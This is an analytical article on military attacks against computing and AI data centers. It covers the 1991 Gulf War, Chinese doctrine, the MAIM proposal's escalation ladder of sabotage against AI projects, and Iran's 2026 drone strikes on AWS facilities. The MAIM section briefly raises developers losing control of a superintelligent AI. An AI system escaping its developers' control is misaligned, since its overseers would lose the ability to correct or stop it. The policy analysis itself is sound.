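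Arkin thinks the bombing of Baghdad had little identifiable military effect. This may go too far, because he relied on Iraqi officials who had reason to boast about how well they coped. The U.S. Air Force survey found that Baghdad probably no longer had enough communications to direct a long offensive against mobile forces in real time. But Iraq could fight a defensive war with a small part of its network, because an army dug into fixed positions needed few orders. The coalition also had a reason to leave some links working, because it could listen to them.

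The U.S. Air Force survey attributes the collapse of Iraq's army in Kuwait mostly to weeks of air attacks on the army itself and its supply routes, rather than to the strikes on Iraq's leadership. Many soldiers had come to believe that their own tanks attracted bombs, and some abandoned them when the shooting started. The coalition took about 86,000 prisoners. The strikes on strategic targets probably contributed too, but without Iraqi records nobody could measure how much.

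The coalition's attacks degraded Iraq's command system but did not paralyze the state. They slowed communications, drove officials out of their offices and made large movements harder to coordinate, but the government could still give orders and use force at home. When Kurds in the north and Shiites in the south rebelled immediately after the war, Saddam had enough control left to crush both rebellions. Arkin points out that unrest was worse in the places the coalition had bombed most heavily, such as Basra, than in Baghdad, although the heavily bombed regions were already hostile to the regime.

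The campaign became a model despite these doubts. Davis writes in *The USAF in the Persian Gulf War* that the Air Force used it as a template in Bosnia, Serbia and Afghanistan, and that Warden's emphasis on targeting enemy leadership strongly influenced the officers who planned the Balkan campaigns. Critics still argue about the lesson. An article in War on the Rocks contends that long campaigns against an enemy's supplies and movement have a record of winning wars, and that airmen have neglected them in the hope of a single decisive blow.

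### System destruction warfare

Chinese officers studied the Gulf War closely, and the doctrine of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) now also aims to paralyze the enemy. *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare* (Engstrom 2018), a RAND Corporation study, is the best-known account of this doctrine in English. The doctrine treats war as a contest between "operational systems", which are all the forces, sensors, networks and staffs that a military combines for a campaign. The PLA expects to win by stopping the enemy's system from working, without having to destroy most of the enemy's forces.

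Joel Wuthnow of the US National Defense University lists five components of an operational system: command, firepower, information confrontation, reconnaissance and intelligence, and support. Information confrontation is the struggle over networks and signals, for example through cyberattacks and jamming. An enemy whose system no longer functions is expected to lose "the will and ability to resist". Wuthnow adds the condition that China's own system must keep functioning. The National Interest's *China Has Big Plans to Win the Next War It Fights* explains that the PLA therefore thinks it must dominate every domain, including space, cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum, whereas dominating one or two was once often enough.

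The US Army's training command, TRADOC, describes a typical Chinese order of attack in *Emulating China's Systems Confrontation Warfare Concept for U.S. Army Training* (2025). Chinese forces would first use missiles, jamming or cyberattacks against command posts and headquarters to paralyze decision-making. They would then attack advanced weapons, then support systems, and finally try to break the enemy's morale. They would give information networks high priority throughout, because they regard the network as the central nervous system of a fighting force. A US Joint Staff report quoted in OODA Loop's *What You Should Know About China's Destruction Warfare Doctrine* similarly describes attacks on the "linkages and nodes" that hold a networked force together.

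Warden put a country's leaders at the center, whereas the PLA concentrates on the military system that carries out their decisions. This aim is more limited in principle, because China could try to blind and confuse an American force in the Pacific without threatening the government in Washington. But entanglement could make such restraint hard to recognize.

The doctrine treats AI mainly as something for the PLA to use. A separate RAND report describes plans to apply big data and AI to this kind of warfare as China works towards a "world-class military" by 2050. RAND cautions that success will depend largely on whether the PLA can turn the technology to military use. The doctrine could easily be extended to treat the other side's AI compute as a target. A data center that turned satellite images into lists of targets for American commanders would fit the Joint Staff's description of a node.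 China has not fought a large war since 1979, though, so the doctrine is evidence of what its planners intend but not of what would happen if they tried it.

### Applying the record to an enemy's computing

Judging by the Iraqi case, an attacker should expect to degrade an enemy's computing for a time, but not to paralyze the enemy. The coalition controlled the air, knew the floor plans of some of its targets and could strike them repeatedly for six weeks, yet the network had more spare routes than it expected. Anyone attacking a major power's data centers would probably know less about the targets and have less time.

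Iraq also had five months to prepare, and its ministries used the time to move their files and staff. A government that expected attacks on its data centers could similarly copy its most important models to other sites and reserve chips for them, but it could not move a large training cluster in the same way. Warning therefore does much more to protect the AI a defender already uses than the models it hopes to build.

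An attacker would also find it hard to tell a destroyed data center from one that could soon reopen. In Iraq, similar uncertainty led the coalition to bomb power plants that may already have stopped running. Repeating strikes to make sure they had worked would be much more dangerous against a nuclear-armed state.

But Iraq may be a poor guide to an attack on cloud computing. The U.S. Air Force survey describes Iraq's communications as modern and highly redundant, which they were by 1991 standards, but much of that redundancy came from mixing old and new technology. No single fault could disable buried cables, microwave towers and couriers together. By contrast, a few companies run most of the world's cloud computing, and each uses much the same control software in many of its data centers. A fault in that software, or a cyberattack on it, could shut down data centers that had not been physically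 attacked. In this respect a cloud may be more like Iraq's electricity grid, which failed on the first night, than its telephone network.

A government also needs more surviving capacity to keep using AI than to keep issuing orders. A withdrawal order is a few sentences long and a courier can carry it, so Saddam could lose most of his network and still command. An army that loses four-fifths of its AI compute and has no reserve has to give up roughly four-fifths of its AI work, because couriers cannot replace several thousand chips. Whether it then fights much worse depends on how well its staff can plan without AI. The Iraqi case doesn't show this, because Iraqi commanders did not depend on computers.

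Other differences favor the defender. A cloud operator with spare chips can move work to another site in minutes, while Iraqi engineers had to find surviving cables and repair exchanges under bombardment. Iraq had almost no means of striking back at the United States, and its missile attacks on Israel and Saudi Arabia did not stop the bombing. A country with long-range missiles could hit the attacker's data centers in return, and a nuclear-armed country could threaten a nuclear strike. The coalition could spend the second, third and fourth weeks looking for targets it had missed, but an attacker facing a nuclear-armed country might have to decide after the first night whether to continue.

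## The 2025 proposal to deter superintelligence by threatening data centers

In March 2025, three Americans published *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which considers attacks on computing between countries that can retaliate against each other with nuclear weapons, unlike Iraq and the United States in 1991. It argues that great powers can deter each other from racing towards superintelligence, which it defines as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, because each can sabotage the other's project. The paper calls this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers.

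The idea of bombing data centers to stop dangerous AI predates the 2025 proposal. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called in TIME magazine for an international moratorium on the most advanced AI. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) quotes his view that members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement violated it. Yudkowsky wanted force to uphold an agreement, while Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to use sabotage for their own safety, with or without an agreement. They doubt that a voluntary moratorium would work, because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid and no government could verify that its rivals had stopped.

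### Why a rival's lead might threaten a state's survival

If only one country had superintelligence, it could develop new weapons much faster than any other. Hendrycks and colleagues describe two degrees of advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its rivals without disabling their nuclear forces, for example with a cyberweapon that destroyed their infrastructure all at once. With a "strategic monopoly", it could escape nuclear retaliation, perhaps by locating every submarine and mobile missile launcher or by building an effective missile defense. The paper compares such a state's power over its rivals to that of the Conquistadors over the Aztecs.

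They think the most likely route to a monopoly is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help. In their example, a developer builds a system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed and makes 10,000 copies of it. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, the developer would gain a decade of advances in a year. A country with a lead of a few months could then end up far ahead.

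The developer might also lose control of the AI it had built, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider the default outcome of an all-out recursion with present safeguards. The developer's rivals therefore have reason to fear the project whether it succeeds or fails, since success would leave them at the developer's mercy and failure could endanger everyone. In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja replied to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, adding that even the developer's allies would be alarmed, because a loss of control would threaten them too.

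### From espionage to missile strikes

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a government with this fear could act on it because an AI project is much easier to damage than to protect. The largest training clusters are above ground, where nobody can defend them against hypersonic missiles, and burying them would add years and enormous cost. Training results are also unpredictable, so a developer may not realize that sabotage caused a disappointing model. Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most AI companies is lax and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

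The proposal ranks possible attacks from least to most violent. The last column of the table below, on what the victim would notice, is inferred from the descriptions of the attacks.

| Step | What the attacker does | What the victim would probably notice |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Spies on the project's staff, messages and facilities | Usually nothing |
| Covert sabotage | Steals the model or quietly degrades its training | Poor results or failing chips, with no obvious cause |
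| Overt cyberattack | Deletes code or disables a data center or power plant | A sudden outage that is clearly an attack |
| Physical attack | Strikes data centers or the power plants that supply them | Destruction on its own territory |
| Broader hostilities | Strikes many data centers or threatens targets unrelated to AI | Something close to war |

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are "likely unnecessary" because the lower steps would usually be enough. But the possibility of a missile strike strengthens the lower steps, because a developer then knows that better computer security will not make its project safe.

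*Superintelligence Strategy* concludes that any state bidding for an AI monopoly must expect a rival to disable its project before it is finished. Because such sabotage depends on weaknesses that AI projects already have, the paper says that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) describes the current situation between the AI powers and does not need a treaty. It also recommends that governments preserve this situation. Critics have complained that the description and the recommendation are hard to separate.

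### The conditions for a stable standoff

Hendrycks and colleagues think states will have to work to keep the standoff stable. They want rivals to discuss the escalation ladder in advance, so that a government hit by a limited cyberattack does not mistake it for the start of a war. They recommend building large AI data centers far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also want states to improve their cyberweapons, which would make missile strikes less necessary, and to keep large numbers of AI chips away from terrorists and reckless governments.

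Rivals would also need to distinguish a dangerous project from a data center that answers customers' questions. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would examine a site's code and report only whether it complied, to protect trade secrets. They also propose understandings, modeled on the 1972 ABM Treaty, that neither side will fortify its largest clusters.

The standoff is meant to last years, not decades. During that time, states that wanted more capable AI would have a reason to accept inspections, because openness would reduce the risk of sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that threats will lead to agreements that each side can verify and enforce.

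### The decision to attack, in an invented example

A simple calculation shows which of these claims matter most. Suppose that a state is deciding whether to sabotage a rival's AI project. It attacks if

*d* × *L* > *C* + *r* × *W*

Here *d* is how much sabotage reduces the chance of the outcome the attacker fears, and *L* is the loss from that outcome. *C* is the attacker's loss from the attack itself, including diplomatic damage. *r* is the chance that the attack leads to war, and *W* is the loss from that war.

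The numbers in this example are invented. Let *L* be 100, *C* 5, *r* 0.1 and *W* 100, so the right-hand side is 15. If sabotage cuts the chance of the feared outcome by 30 percentage points, *d* is 0.3 and the left-hand side is 30, so the state attacks. If *d* is only 0.1, the left-hand side is 10 and the state holds back. The state is indifferent when *d* is 0.15.

Researchers at RAND have studied the same decision without putting numbers on it. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) gives a framework for judging when leaders might go to war over artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can match or exceed humans across a broad range of tasks. *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), a newsletter by a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, lists the four variables in the published version: the expected shift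 in power, the effectiveness of preventive action, its costs, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

The first three variables correspond roughly to *L*, *d* and the right-hand side of the inequality. Leaders who believe conflict is inevitable will interpret *r* differently, counting only the additional risk of war that their attack creates. If they think the attack adds just 2 percentage points, the right-hand side falls from 15 to 7, and even the weaker sabotage, worth 10, becomes attractive. Such leaders may also prefer to fight before their rival grows stronger.

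### Would superintelligence bring domination?

The proposal needs *L* to be very large, and several critics doubt that it is. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that the United States and China have stayed only months apart in AI. The country behind could also steal the finished model, or protect its nuclear forces well enough to retaliate against a rival with better AI. Michael Mazarr of RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that superintelligence will emerge through many small steps and arrive in some fields long before others, so no single moment will let one country impose its will on the rest.

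*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study by the Center for a New American Security, similarly concludes that a country with AGI would still need to find tasks the AGI could do at a reasonable cost, and then turn the results into wealth or military power. New drugs need trials and new weapons need factories, which gives rivals time to respond.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the present gap is a poor guide, because a recursion could quickly turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. They note that leading AI companies are planning for automated research, and argue that states cannot base their security on the hope that these companies are wrong. This is a good reason for a government to watch AI projects closely, but a weaker reason to attack one, since an attack could also endanger the attacker's survival.

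Those risks depend on *W*. If a nuclear war would be ten times as bad as domination by a rival, *W* is 1,000 and the right-hand side of the inequality is 105. Even sabotage certain to work would gain only 100, so the state should not attack. To justify an attack, leaders must believe either that domination would be nearly as bad as nuclear war or that they can keep *r* very small. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on both beliefs, using their account of superweapons to support the first and the lower steps of the ladder to support the second.

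Wildeford and Delaney doubt that *r* would be small. The United States said in its 2018 nuclear posture review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and a missile strike on an American data center would be a much greater provocation. Wildeford and Delaney think China's leaders might risk American domination rather than launch such a strike. If American leaders expect that, China's threat will not deter them.

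*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine a state going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that seems harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and states might do so again if they clearly saw an intelligence explosion under way in a rival's country. Clark sees an awkward choice for people who advise governments, because leaders who understand how powerful AI may become are also more likely to consider attacking.

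### Seeing the danger in time

A government can sabotage a project only if it knows that the project has become dangerous. Incoming nuclear missiles are unmistakable, but AI improves by small steps, none of which is an obvious reason to attack. Wildeford and Delaney compare this to slicing a salami, since a country could advance a little at a time without provoking a response.

MIRI argues that no clear line separates dangerous research from ordinary research. A model that is better at writing software will probably also be better at AI research, and developers often cannot predict what their next model will do. They can also improve a model considerably after training it. A foreign government would have to judge these things from a distance, and if automated research advanced quickly, the government might discover the danger too late. In the example, late discovery reduces *d*, because sabotage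 does little to a project that has already succeeded.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation on their own would be recognizable, and that in most projections this process would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They also deny that deterrence requires precise red lines. American generals have never specified how destructive a cyberattack must be to bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has shut down the American power grid. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is short for artificial superintelligence) gives a similar example. Russia does not know exactly which of its aircraft a NATO country would shoot down, but it would probably send more if it were sure they were safe.

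These comparisons show that a vague threat can discourage a deliberate act. AI development is harder to deter this way because a company may approach the point that would trigger an attack without deciding to, by improving its product every few months. The attacker would have to choose when to strike, and the victim might sincerely believe it had done nothing new.

Inspections would help, but MIRI argues that Hendrycks and colleagues' plan for getting them is circular. The plan relies on the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept inspection, but a government needs information from inside a project before it can credibly threaten to sabotage it at the right time. A government could instead threaten other targets until the rival opened its data centers, but many governments would regard this as blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja think that rivals would still prefer mutual visibility to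 an uncontrolled race. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which examines the threat of sabotage as one of several possible futures for AI, also treats stability as dependent on both sides having enough visibility and enough ability to sabotage.

### Dispersed computing, saved copies and delay

Sabotage may also fail because the important parts of a project are not at the site attacked. Wildeford and Delaney expect that developers could train models across several sites or build hidden sites. Attacking a building also cannot destroy an algorithm that researchers already know. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

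This objection is stronger against destroying a country's whole AI industry than against stopping its largest training run, which usually needs one big cluster. But it will matter more if developers learn to train leading models with fewer chips or across slower connections. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM suggested that states which value their mutual vulnerability might agree to keep their AI compute concentrated. This would leave their most valuable projects exposed, so they would agree only if they trusted their rivals to keep to the agreement.

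Successful sabotage might still only delay a project. MIRI points out that developers monitor training closely and can go back to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. They could also switch off their machines as soon as they noticed an attack on the hardware. In the strategy games that MIRI describes, players for the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both projects continued at a slower pace. MIRI reports that no attack in these games had halted AI development, but acknowledges that the sample was small.

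Having to strike repeatedly raises both the attacker's costs and the risk of war. Suppose that in the example a state needs three attacks to reach a *d* of 0.3, and that each costs 5 and carries a 10 percent risk of war. The total risk of war is then about 27 percent, and the right-hand side of the inequality rises to about 42. The gain is still 30, so the state would not begin the campaign if it knew this. It might begin if it expected the first attack to be enough.

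Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a few years' delay is the goal, because states could use the time to develop better inspections and safeguards. Whether a given delay is worth a risk of war therefore depends on what governments would do with it. An agreement reached in that time could change the outcome, but the attacker would be worse off if both sides simply rebuilt their clusters in safer places.

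Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, also object that a state which gives up its AI project under threat loses much the same as a state whose project a rival destroys, so it may as well continue and hope that the attack fails or never comes. The comparison is a little too simple, because stopping early saves money and avoids a violent crisis. But the basic point is correct. The inequality explains when a rival would attack, and deterrence also requires the developer to prefer stopping.

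Hendrycks and Khoja say the threat would be useful even against a determined developer. The developer would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and it might choose slower and less risky methods. If it ignored repeated warnings, other states would have better evidence of its intentions. These benefits are plausible, but they would slow a race without preventing it.

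Delaney estimated the likelihood of the whole sequence, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gave a 70 percent chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he gave a 60 percent chance that China would delay the American program by at least six months through sabotage, and if that happened, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about 25 percent. The figures are personal judgments, but they show that the argument can be reasonable at every step and still probably fail.

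### The temptation to strike early

The most serious objection is that the proposal could lead to war. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other's projects with growing suspicion because neither knows when the critical moment will come. Their concern resembles Schelling's, since a country afraid of missing the danger will act on weaker evidence.

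In the example, a leader who thinks there is an even chance that a rival's project is harmless must halve *d*, from 0.3 to 0.15, which makes the two sides of the inequality equal. The leader would ordinarily wait for better intelligence. But if the rival will soon finish moving its project underground, waiting would reduce *d* further, perhaps until sabotage was no longer worth attempting. The leader must then attack on doubtful evidence or give up the option.

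Hendrycks and Khoja accept that bad intelligence and sudden breakthroughs could cause premature attacks. They attribute this danger to the race for superintelligence itself and argue that their proposal would reduce it, because rivals would have discussed their intentions and could begin with mild sabotage. They also concede that countries with weak AI programs, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals' projects or stealing their models.

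*Against racing to AGI* (2025) opposes a race and credits MAIM with encouraging both sides to slow down, but warns that better security and surveillance could make the milder options, covert sabotage and cyberattacks, infeasible. States would then have to rely on missile threats alone, which it calls dangerously unstable. A company that protects its models against criminals and spies, as governments often urge, would unintentionally push its country's rivals towards threatening missile strikes.

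Mazarr also objects to the comparison with mutual assured destruction. He argues that the Cold War stayed peaceful because neither superpower could gain from striking first, whereas MAIM depends on states being ready to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that the two differ, saying that MAIM relies on preemption and does not need retaliation. However, many of the attacks they describe would be preventive rather than preemptive. The nuclear analogy supports MAIM less than the name suggests, because the vulnerability of data centers mainly makes attack easier.

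Burdette and Demelash judge war over AGI to be unlikely overall, but they find that a preventive attack is more likely to come from a state trying to keep a monopoly on AGI than from one trying to prevent a monopoly. A state that already had AGI might have better intelligence and weapons, and so could expect its attack to succeed with less harm to itself. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, worry mostly about states that have fallen behind attacking the leader.

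### Osirak, Stuxnet and the 2025 strikes on Iran

No state is known to have attacked a rival's AI training cluster to prevent superintelligence, so the best evidence comes from sabotage against nuclear programs. Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert attacks on AI training with Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian enrichment equipment. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also mentions Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work and American cyberattacks on the program of North Korea, which still built nuclear weapons.

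On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's French-built Osirak reactor before it had begun operating, and all of them returned. Iraq was at war with Iran and could do little in reply. But Saddam Hussein then put more people and money into a secret program to enrich uranium. Foreign intelligence services missed much of the program before the 1991 war, and international inspectors uncovered and dismantled it only after Iraq's defeat. Historians still disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or made Saddam more determined to build one.

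The Osirak attack suggests that, in an AI race, *d* has to describe the whole effort and not just one building. The attack eliminated the chance that Osirak would produce material for a bomb, but it had much less effect on the chance that Iraq would eventually get a bomb, and it made Iraq's next attempt harder to detect. A country that lost a famous AI data center might also rebuild in secret.

Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, is the closest match to the ladder's covert steps. It made centrifuges at Natanz, in Iran, spin at damaging speeds while showing the operators normal readings. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel. According to MIRI, it probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Iran replaced the broken machines and then enriched more uranium than before. The attack did not start a war, which supports the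 claim that covert sabotage has a low *r*, but it delayed Iran only briefly.

In June 2025, Israel and the United States openly attacked the same program. Israel began bombing nuclear and military sites on 13 June and killed several leading scientists. On 22 June, American aircraft dropped their heaviest bunker-piercing bombs on the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. Iran launched missiles at an American air base in Qatar after giving warning, and a ceasefire followed within two days.

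President Trump said the attack had obliterated the sites. American military intelligence estimated in a leaked early assessment that it had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, and the Pentagon later said up to two years. International inspectors could no longer verify where Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium was. Little more than eight months after the ceasefire, Iran was fighting the United States again and bombing Amazon's data centers in the Gulf. In September 2025, when Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to American preemption of Iran's nuclear program, the ceasefire was holding and the comparison looked more encouraging.

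Each of these attacks caused damage without starting a nuclear war, but neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, so the attackers could reasonably regard *r* × *W* as small. Hendrycks and colleagues also mention two cases in which the target would have been a major power. After the Second World War, the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s American officials considered crippling China's nuclear program. The United States did neither, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. These cases are closer to an AI race between great powers, and they suggest that leaders can greatly fear a rival's future weapons and still decide not to attack.

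### Arguments since the 2026 attacks

Wildeford and Delaney called missile strikes on data centers "beyond the pale" when they criticized the proposal. Iran, Russia and Ukraine have since carried out such strikes, so governments may now find the threat easier to imagine. However, these countries attacked during existing wars, mostly to hurt an economy or an army. None was trying to prevent superintelligence, so the attacks are weak evidence of whether a state would start a war for that purpose.

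In response to the danger of an AI race, RAND researchers have looked for ways to make attacks less rewarding. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, April 2026) recommends making the American AI industry more resilient, so that the country could withstand a rival's attack or a rival's lead. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI development, and that each keep up with the other's progress so that neither fears falling decisively behind. These ideas conflict with MAIM, which depends on the largest AI projects remaining easy to disable.

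In the CNAS study, published in August 2026, Jacob Stokes recommends that the United States hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. He thinks that in an extreme case the government should consider military strikes on the data centers that train and run a Chinese AGI system, possibly before the system is complete. He warns that planners would have to weigh the risk of general war. That risk makes the exercise valuable, because officials would have to estimate how much delay each option would bring and how China would respond. They might conclude, without starting a war, that strikes would gain only a few months.

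## Iran's attacks on data centers in the Gulf, 2026

Iran attacked Amazon's data centers during a conventional war with the United States and Israel, which began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran responded by firing hundreds of missiles and drones at Israel and the Gulf states that host American bases, including the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain. Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services, runs a region (a group of data centers) in both countries.

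### The strikes of 1 March

On 1 March, drones hit two Amazon data centers in the UAE, and another drone landed nearby and damaged a third, in Bahrain. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, two of the UAE region's three availability zones went offline, and one zone in Bahrain lost power. Amazon reported structural damage and problems with power delivery. In some buildings, fire suppression systems also caused water damage, which can ruin servers that the blast and fire did not reach.

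For the first day, Amazon said only that "objects" had caused "sparks and fire", according to EnterpriseAM, a business news publisher whose own website depended on the region. An early 404 Media headline described missile strikes on Dubai, before Amazon said that drones were responsible. Amazon confirmed the drone strikes nearly 36 hours after it first reported a disruption, as The Stack noted, and it declined to answer questions beyond its status page. Most of the public evidence about the damage therefore comes from Amazon's notices to its customers.

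Iran may not have hit all three sites on the same day. UNIDIR and Tom's Hardware date all the strikes to 1 March. But Red Hat's *AWS Outage* (2026), the log of a software company that runs services on Amazon's cloud, records the loss of one UAE zone on 1 March and adds the second only on 2 March. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a record of Amazon's outage notices, includes a notice from the morning of 2 March about the Bahrain power failure. These are the times when companies published notices, and the drones may have struck many hours earlier. Nearly simultaneous hits on two zones would suggest that Iran wanted to overwhelm Amazon's backup arrangements, while hits a day apart would fit a general barrage equally well.

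### What stopped working, and for how long

The outage in the UAE interrupted Amazon's basic services for renting servers, storing files and running databases. Emirates NBD, First Abu Dhabi Bank and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank reported disruptions, as did the ride-hailing and delivery company Careem and the payment firms Hubpay and Alaan.

Because two zones failed, even customers who kept copies in separate zones could lose both. On 1 March Red Hat advised customers to move their work to another zone in the UAE. By the following evening it was advising them to recover from backups in another region, preferably in Europe.

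On 3 March, the control panel customers use to manage their servers worked again, but most of the services behind it were still offline. From 4 March, Amazon sent updates privately to affected customers, which makes it hard to say when each service returned. Many customers moved to Amazon data centers in Europe, the United States and Asia instead of waiting, and Careem, Hubpay, Alaan and the delivery app Talabat were soon running again. EnterpriseAM also moved its website, and had to restore missing data by hand from its own computers.

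Amazon's own facilities took far longer to recover. On 2 March Amazon expected repairs to the damaged Bahrain zone to take "many hours", but in April a second zone there failed and the whole region went offline. Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility* (2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards, who run much of the country's missile and drone arsenal, claimed an attack on an Amazon building in Bahrain, and that a Bahraini ministry reported a fire at a company's facility.

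Amazon announced on 15 September that it could not recover some customers' data. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) gives the details for each region, and the table below compares them with the first reports.

| Availability zone | March 2026 | Amazon's position on 15 September |
|---|---|---|
| UAE, zone 1 | Not reported offline | Recovery work continues |
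| UAE, zone 2 | Offline from 1 March | Cannot restore data held only there |
| UAE, zone 3 | Offline by 2 March | Recovery work continues |
| Bahrain, first zone hit | Without power by 2 March | Cannot restore data held only in Bahrain |
| Bahrain, second zone hit | Running until April | Cannot restore data held only in Bahrain |

Amazon said the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ [availability zone] services are designed to withstand", according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Amazon had begun advising customers to leave after the first Bahrain zone failed, and most moved their files before the second failed in April. Iraqi ministries had also used advance warning to move their files before the 1991 war. Amazon customers who stayed and had no other copy lost their data permanently.

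The Guards made a larger claim in July, when their aerospace force said it had hit Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). No independent source has confirmed this. The Bahrain region had been offline since April, so the missiles could not have interrupted its services, but they could have destroyed equipment from which Amazon still hoped to recover data. In a September statement, Amazon blamed damage across several zones but did not say which attack had caused it.

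### The Bank Sepah strike and Iran's target lists

On 11 March, a strike also hit a data center in Tehran linked to Bank Sepah, a state-owned bank with long-standing ties to Iran's armed forces. Iran blamed the United States and Israel. *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent, attributes an attack on an Iranian data center to the United States, and probably refers to this one.

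The attackers' motive is as hard to establish as Iran's. If Bank Sepah's computers handled military pay and purchases, stopping them would hamper the armed forces. But the bank also serves ordinary Iranians, who would lose access to their money. The strike may not have been a response to the attacks on Amazon, because the United States and Israel were already bombing many kinds of targets in Iran.

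Later that spring, the Guards published a list of American technology companies that they considered legitimate targets. It included Nvidia, Microsoft, Apple and Google, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *IA : l'Iran promet des surprises aux USA* (2026). In *Iran Has Found the AI Bubble’s Pressure Point*, Larry Johnson, a former CIA analyst who writes a strongly partisan newsletter, says that the Iranian news agency Tasnim first named about 30 sites belonging to companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Palantir, and that a few weeks later a channel run by the Guards named 17 American companies, including the bank JPMorgan Chase and the carmaker Tesla. If Johnson is right, the threat first covered companies that sell computing to armed forces, then widened to well-known American companies of many kinds.

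Iran also threatened Stargate UAE, an AI campus that OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 are building near Abu Dhabi. Its first phase will cost about $30 billion. Iran's Mehr news agency gives the planned capacity of the whole campus as five gigawatts, about five times that of New Carlisle, the largest site in Epoch AI's ranking. Mehr also points out that the campus is near Al Dhafra, an air base that hosts American troops. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the original plan covered ten square miles, but the UAE has since put it under review.

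The outages at Amazon affected ordinary cloud services, and Amazon did not report losing a training run or an AI model. Stargate UAE is meant to hold chips for advanced AI, which is an important difference for strategic stability. An attack there would destroy AI compute on a large scale, but it would not stop OpenAI's work, because the company has other Stargate sites in the United States.

### The warnings of October and November

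Iran repeated its threats in the autumn, when renewed war looked possible. Press TV's *If attacked again, Iran will target US tech assets* (2026), published on 12 October, carries an interview with Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council. He warned that Iran would target data centers and AI sites across the region if it were attacked again. According to La Nouvelle Tribune, he valued the exposed assets at more than $2 trillion, but he offered no independent support for the figure. Other Iranian officials threatened undersea cables.

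Iranian security officials told Reuters that Tehran had detailed plans to cut cables in the Gulf and would try to prevent repairs. The Times of Israel's *Tehran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes* also quotes a Revolutionary Guards general as saying Iran could target seven major internet cables beneath the Strait of Hormuz. The effect outside the Gulf might be small, since less than 1 percent of international bandwidth passes through the strait, according to the research firm TeleGeography.

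Cutting cables in the Gulf would make attacks on data centers there more damaging. In March, customers recovered by moving their work abroad or restoring it from backups there, which required network links. If Iran cut enough of those links first, companies would find it harder to get their data out of a damaged region. Cutting cables could also make an undamaged data center much less useful by disconnecting it from users in other countries.

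Speaking to CNN on 30 November, Rezaei threatened American data centers still under construction. According to IBTimes UK's *Greatest Economic Crisis of the Century*, he said that "the heart of the US economy is now right under our feet" and predicted a crisis worse than that of 1929. He named no sites and did not say that anyone had ordered an attack.

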